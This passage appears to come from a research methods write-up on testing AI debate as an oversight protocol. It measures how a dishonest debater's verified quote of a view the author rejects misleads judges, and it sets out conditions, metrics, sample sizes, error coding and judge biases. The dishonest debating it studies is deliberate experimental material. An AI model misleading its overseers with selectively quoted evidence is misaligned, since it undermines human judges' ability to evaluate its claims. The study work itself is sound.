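| Consultancy | One adviser's case and answers to the judge's questions | What an opponent adds, compared with debate |
| Debate, quote allowed | Both debaters' cases, which may include the shared sentence | How often judges go wrong when the quote is available |
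| Debate, quote withheld | Both debaters' cases without the shared sentence | The harm the quote does, compared with the other debate |
| Full text | The whole essay | Whether the question has an answer that these judges can find |

To withhold the quote, researchers can set the quote check to reject any quote that contains the shared sentence or a run of, say, five words from it. The ban has to cover both debaters, because the honest one might otherwise show the judge the sentence while rebutting it. Deleting the sentence from the debaters' copies would be worse, because the "that" in the next sentence, "Anyone who believes that should visit Orrin", would have nothing to refer to. The dishonest debater can still claim that the author fears for the shops, so the comparison measures the effect of adding a verified quote to that claim.

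Researchers also need to run a new debate without the quote, keeping the text, debaters and instructions the same. If they just cut the quote from a finished transcript, the opponent's replies would still refer to it. Two debates with the same setup will differ by chance, so it's better to run several on each text.

In consultancy, Khan and colleagues ran every question twice, once with a consultant for each answer. A test of quotes of views the author rejects needs both versions too, or judges could learn that the consultant is always wrong. But only the dishonest consultant has a reason to use such a quote, so researchers should report the dishonest consultant's sessions separately.

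A person who has read one version of the Harnley essay can't fairly judge the other. Seven conditions and two versions make 14 combinations, so someone who judges 14 different pairs can see each combination once. However, a judge who reads several full essays may start to expect rejected views in every essay. Carro and colleagues avoided this carry-over by giving each participant a single debate, which takes many more people.

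### Three scores

The misleading effect is the difference between two error rates on the rejecting texts:

misleading effect = error rate with the quote allowed − error rate with the quote withheld.

If judges are wrong 30% of the time with the quote allowed and 15% with it withheld, the misleading effect is 15 percentage points. Some dishonest debaters will not use the quote even when allowed to. If, for example, they use it in 60% of debates and the misleading effect is 9 points, the harm in those debates is about 9 / 0.6 = 15 points, assuming withholding the quote doesn't affect the other debates. Sorting the "allowed" debates by whether the quote appears would be less reliable, since debaters may use it mostly when they have little other support for their case.

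The correction rate covers only the items that the quote alone got wrong:

correction rate = items misjudged from the quote alone but judged correctly after debate / items misjudged from the quote alone.

The same model can judge both the quote and the debate, because a fresh copy has no access to its first answer. People may remember theirs, so one group should judge the quote and another the debate. A group misjudges an item if most of its members get it wrong. If the first group misjudges 60 items and the second gets 42 of those right, the correction rate is 70%.

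Some of that improvement would happen without any debate, because judges will have gotten a few of the items wrong through bad luck. Another group should therefore judge the same 60 items from the quote alone. If that group gets 15% right, debate accounts for roughly 55 of the 70 points.

A judge who tossed a coin after every debate would correct 50% of their wrong initial judgments. Researchers can expose this by also reporting how many correct judgments become wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports both rates for people judging claims about COVID-19. Among those who started out confident, the correction rate was higher after consultancy (41.9%) than after debate (33.3%), though the difference could be due to chance. But they also changed 26.7% of their right answers to wrong ones after consultancy, compared with 13.1% after debate.

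The over-suspicion rate comes from the endorsing texts, in debates with the quote allowed:

over-suspicion rate = wrong judgments on endorsing texts / all judgments on endorsing texts.

On these texts the quote is good evidence, and a judge who gets the question wrong has usually failed to believe it.

### The judge who distrusts every quote

Suppose three judges each see debates about 100 pairs. For simplicity, assume that the quote alone misled the first group on all 100 rejecting texts, and that each judge makes 15 errors when the quote is withheld. The other numbers are also invented.

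| Judge | Errors on 100 rejecting texts, quote allowed | Misleading effect | Correction rate | Over-suspicion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts most quotes | 60 | +45 points | 40% | 5% |
| Distrusts every quote | 5 | −10 points | 95% | 95% |
| Weighs the evidence | 20 | +5 points | 80% | 15% |

The distrustful judge nearly always answers that the author disagrees with the quoted sentence. That answer is correct on rejecting texts, so this judge has the best scores of the three for misleading effect and correction rate, and the quote seems to help it. But it is wrong on 95 of the 100 endorsing texts, and its accuracy over both versions is 50%, no better than chance. The trusting judge's accuracy is 67.5%, and that of the judge who weighs the evidence is 82.5%.

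Psychologists who study false news also distinguish between how well people tell true information from false and how readily they accept information of any kind (*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*). In a meta-analysis with 194,438 participants, *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, people rated true news as much more accurate than false news (a standardized difference of 1.12). They were slightly better at doubting false news than at believing true news (0.32).

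Training against misinformation can make people more doubtful without making them better at telling true from false. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* cites recent studies in which such training may have made people more likely to call any statement false. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, found no evidence that a training game helped people in India tell true headlines from fake ones. Warning debate judges about quotes of views the author rejects could fail in the same way. Researchers who try this warning, or any of the other remedies, should test it both on quotes of views the author holds and on quotes of views the author rejects.

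### How many judgments the test needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a fall in errors from 30% with the quote allowed to 15% with it withheld. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding a real difference of this size. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a formula for comparing two proportions, which for these settings is

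n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here n is the number of judgments in each condition, p₁ is 0.30, p₂ is 0.15 and p̄ is their average, 0.225. The numerator is (1.157 + 0.489)² ≈ 2.71 and the denominator is 0.0225, so n is about 121. A simpler formula in Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, gives 118.

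Detecting a smaller effect would take many more judgments, about 540 per condition for a fall from 30% to 22.5%. Running all seven conditions on both versions, with 121 judgments per condition on each version, takes 1,694 judgments.

These figures assume that the judgments are independent, and several questions about one text are not. If an essay hides its rejection marker in a long footnote, judges may get every question about that essay wrong for the same reason. The later errors then reveal little that the first one didn't. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, which Naqvi and colleagues give as

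design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of judgments per text and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With four questions per text and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1.9. The 121 judgments are then worth only about 64 independent ones, and the test needs 230. Asking ten judges the same question about one text causes the same problem. At the same ρ, the design effect is 3.7 and the test needs about 448 judgments.

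The loss can be large. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. Accounting for the grouping of questions by passage made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the test gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent questions would. On another reading test, the standard error grew by 10%. Nobody knows ρ for rejected-view quotes, so a pilot study would have to estimate it.

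The simplest approach is to ask one question per text and spend the budget on more texts. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the values that language models express, cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for the standard correction for grouped data. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual confidence intervals can be wrong with fewer than a few hundred data points. In its simulations of grouped questions, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups was reliable at every sample size.

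Running one model judge many times is no substitute for using more texts either. In an example by Miller, taking two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the score by a third, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

Using the same texts in both debate conditions helps because an essay that is hard in one is usually hard in the other. Researchers can then compare the two verdicts on each text. McNemar's test uses only the texts where those verdicts differ. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) includes the test in a software package for comparing models.

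The correction rate will be less precise than the error rates, because it includes only the texts where the quote alone misled the judge. If that happens on 60% of 121 texts, the correction rate is based on 73 texts. A correction rate of 70% would then have a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

### Coding the errors

An error rate doesn't show whether the errors came from the debater, the judge or the text. The earlier error tables from debate experiments have no category for quotes of views the author rejects, and their labels overlap. For this test, each wrong verdict on a text whose author presents a view and rejects it should get exactly one of four codes. Coders go down the table and assign the first code whose description fits.

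| Cause | How coders recognize it | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous text | New readers of the full essay disagree about the author's view | Rewriting or dropping the item |
| No rejection quoted | No verified quote contains the rejection marker or the author's opposite view | Better honest debaters, or more room to reply |
| Rejection misread | The judge's explanation mentions the rejection but gives it the wrong meaning | More of the surrounding text |
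| Rejection quoted but ignored | The explanation leaves the rejection out or gives it no weight | Better judges or instructions |

The rejection counts as misread if the judge takes "Anyone who believes that should visit Orrin" as a recommendation from someone who shares the belief, and as ignored if the judge writes only that the sentence about the shops was "a direct quote". Telling these errors apart requires judges to explain every verdict in writing and name the quotes that decided it. This distinction will be the least reliable part of the scheme, because an explanation written after the verdict may not give the real reason for it.

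Two coders should work independently, without knowing what the researchers hope to find. They can measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the coders agree on 32 of 40 errors and would agree on 30% by chance, κ is (0.80 − 0.30) / 0.70 ≈ 0.71. They should publish the κ calculated before they discuss their disagreements. If they mostly disagree about whether an error is "ignored" or "misread", merging the two codes would be more honest.

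Coders should also check whether the honest debater quoted a rejection in the debates that judges got right. If the rejection is missing from 40% of the lost debates and 38% of the won ones, its absence probably isn't the main cause of error. Software can do most of this check, because the annotators have already recorded the exact words of each marker.

Even a fairly large test yields few errors to code. A 30% error rate on 121 judgments gives about 36 errors. If half of them have the same cause, the margin of error on that share is 16 percentage points. Errors on texts that endorse the view need a separate but similar coding scheme, which records whether anyone quoted the author's support for the view.

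### Order, length and number of quotes

Model judges can favour an answer because of its position. Khan and colleagues ran every model judgment twice, swapping the answers the second time. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict after the swap while remaining more than 98% confident, so a high confidence score does not rule out this bias. Each human judge needs to see only one order, chosen at random, with the correct answer first half the time. The debaters' order should vary too.

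Longer arguments won more often with a model judge when Khan and colleagues set targets of 100, 200 and 300 words. They then discarded arguments outside a range of 70 to 150 words. In this test, a dishonest debater barred from using the key quote might write less, and the judge might react to the shorter speech. Debaters in both conditions should therefore write the same number of words and quote the same number of characters, with another quote replacing the banned one.

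The number of quotes needs the same treatment, because its effect is hard to predict. Parrish and colleagues' judges favoured answers with more quotes. Citations in AI-written answers are looser evidence than verified quotes, and studies of them have had mixed results. Users in *Search Arena* (2025) liked irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, but users in *SciArena* (2025) preferred citations that supported the claim.

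*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons from *SciArena* and found that people slightly preferred answers with fewer citations but more varied sources. Of four model judges, one was strongly biased against extra citations and two showed no clear bias. With results this mixed, adjusting statistically for the number of quotes afterwards would be guesswork, so it is safer to fix the number in advance.

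### The judge's prior opinion

If judges tend to assume the author shares their opinion of bridges, those who agree with the quoted view will make more errors on the version where the author rejects it and fewer on the version where the author endorses it. These shifts can cancel out in the average for the pair, but they distort the misleading effect and the over-suspicion rate, which are each calculated from only one version.

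Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied how an early belief affects people who oversee AI. They gave 106 people 48 two-answer questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and gave a second probability. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a third.

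The research was meant to catch GPT-4's mistakes, but on average it made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong. Several said they had found nothing that contradicted it. A debate judge could similarly assume that an author agrees with a quoted view if nobody quotes the author rejecting it. GPT-4 also gave half of the participants a list of research questions, which did not improve their accuracy.

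Hearing both sides may reduce the problem. Recchia and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 192 people in a longer version of the paper. Arguments for both answers improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong, but had no clear benefit overall. The experiment used single arguments followed by a chat with the model, so it is weak evidence about a full debate, in which each side can answer the other.

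Averages can hide the influence of prior beliefs. Carro and colleagues instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false belief about a topic before reading a debate. The debate barely changed overall accuracy, which went from 52.3% to 50.8%, but it pushed both groups further towards what they already believed. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among the copies with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those with the false belief.

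Researchers testing rejected-view quotes should therefore ask each judge, before showing any evidence, whether the claim about bridges is true and how likely the author is to believe it. They can ask the first question some days earlier, in a survey that also covers unrelated topics, so that judges don't guess its purpose. They can then pick judges so that about half agree with each quoted view, and report the scores for each half.

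Asking judges for a probability again after the opening statements would show whether the quote changed their estimate and whether the reply reversed the change. But people who have written down an answer may feel committed to it, so a random half of the judges should give a probability only at the end, to show whether the extra question changes verdicts. Recchia and colleagues also used a statistical model that accounts for differences in participants' skill and questions' difficulty, and they published their main hypotheses before collecting data. Both practices would suit this test.

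### What different results would mean

Suppose judges of the rejecting texts are wrong 75% of the time with the quote alone, 30% after a debate that allows the quote, 15% after a debate without it, and 4% with the full text. Debate has corrected many of the errors, but the quote still misleads judges. Stronger debaters might solve the problem if most of the coded errors are "no rejection quoted", but they will not be enough if most are "ignored".

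The results show that debate corrects the misleading impression from the quote only if the error rate with the quote allowed falls close to the rate with it withheld. The over-suspicion rate must also stay low, near the error rate of people who read the full endorsing texts. If it rises, judges have only become more suspicious.

A small difference in error rates between the two debate conditions doesn't by itself show that the quotes are harmless. With 121 independent judgments in each condition, error rates of 16% and 15% are compatible with a misleading effect of up to 10 percentage points. Narrowing the margin of error to 5 points would take about 400 judgments per condition. Researchers should decide before the test the largest effect they would call harmless.

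If the quote alone rarely misleads judges in the final test, debate has little to correct, and a low error rate after debate would not show that the debaters helped. The quotes may have misled the selection panel by chance, or the new judges may be warier.

Other results would mean that the test is faulty. If more than a few percent of full-text judgments are wrong, the questions are unclear or the essays are too hard for these judges. With the quote alone, average accuracy over the two versions has to be about 50%, so a clear departure from that means something else is revealing the answer, such as a file name or a difference in layout. If judges are wrong nearly half the time even with the quote withheld, the honest debaters can't make their case, and a small misleading effect may only mean that the judges were already guessing.
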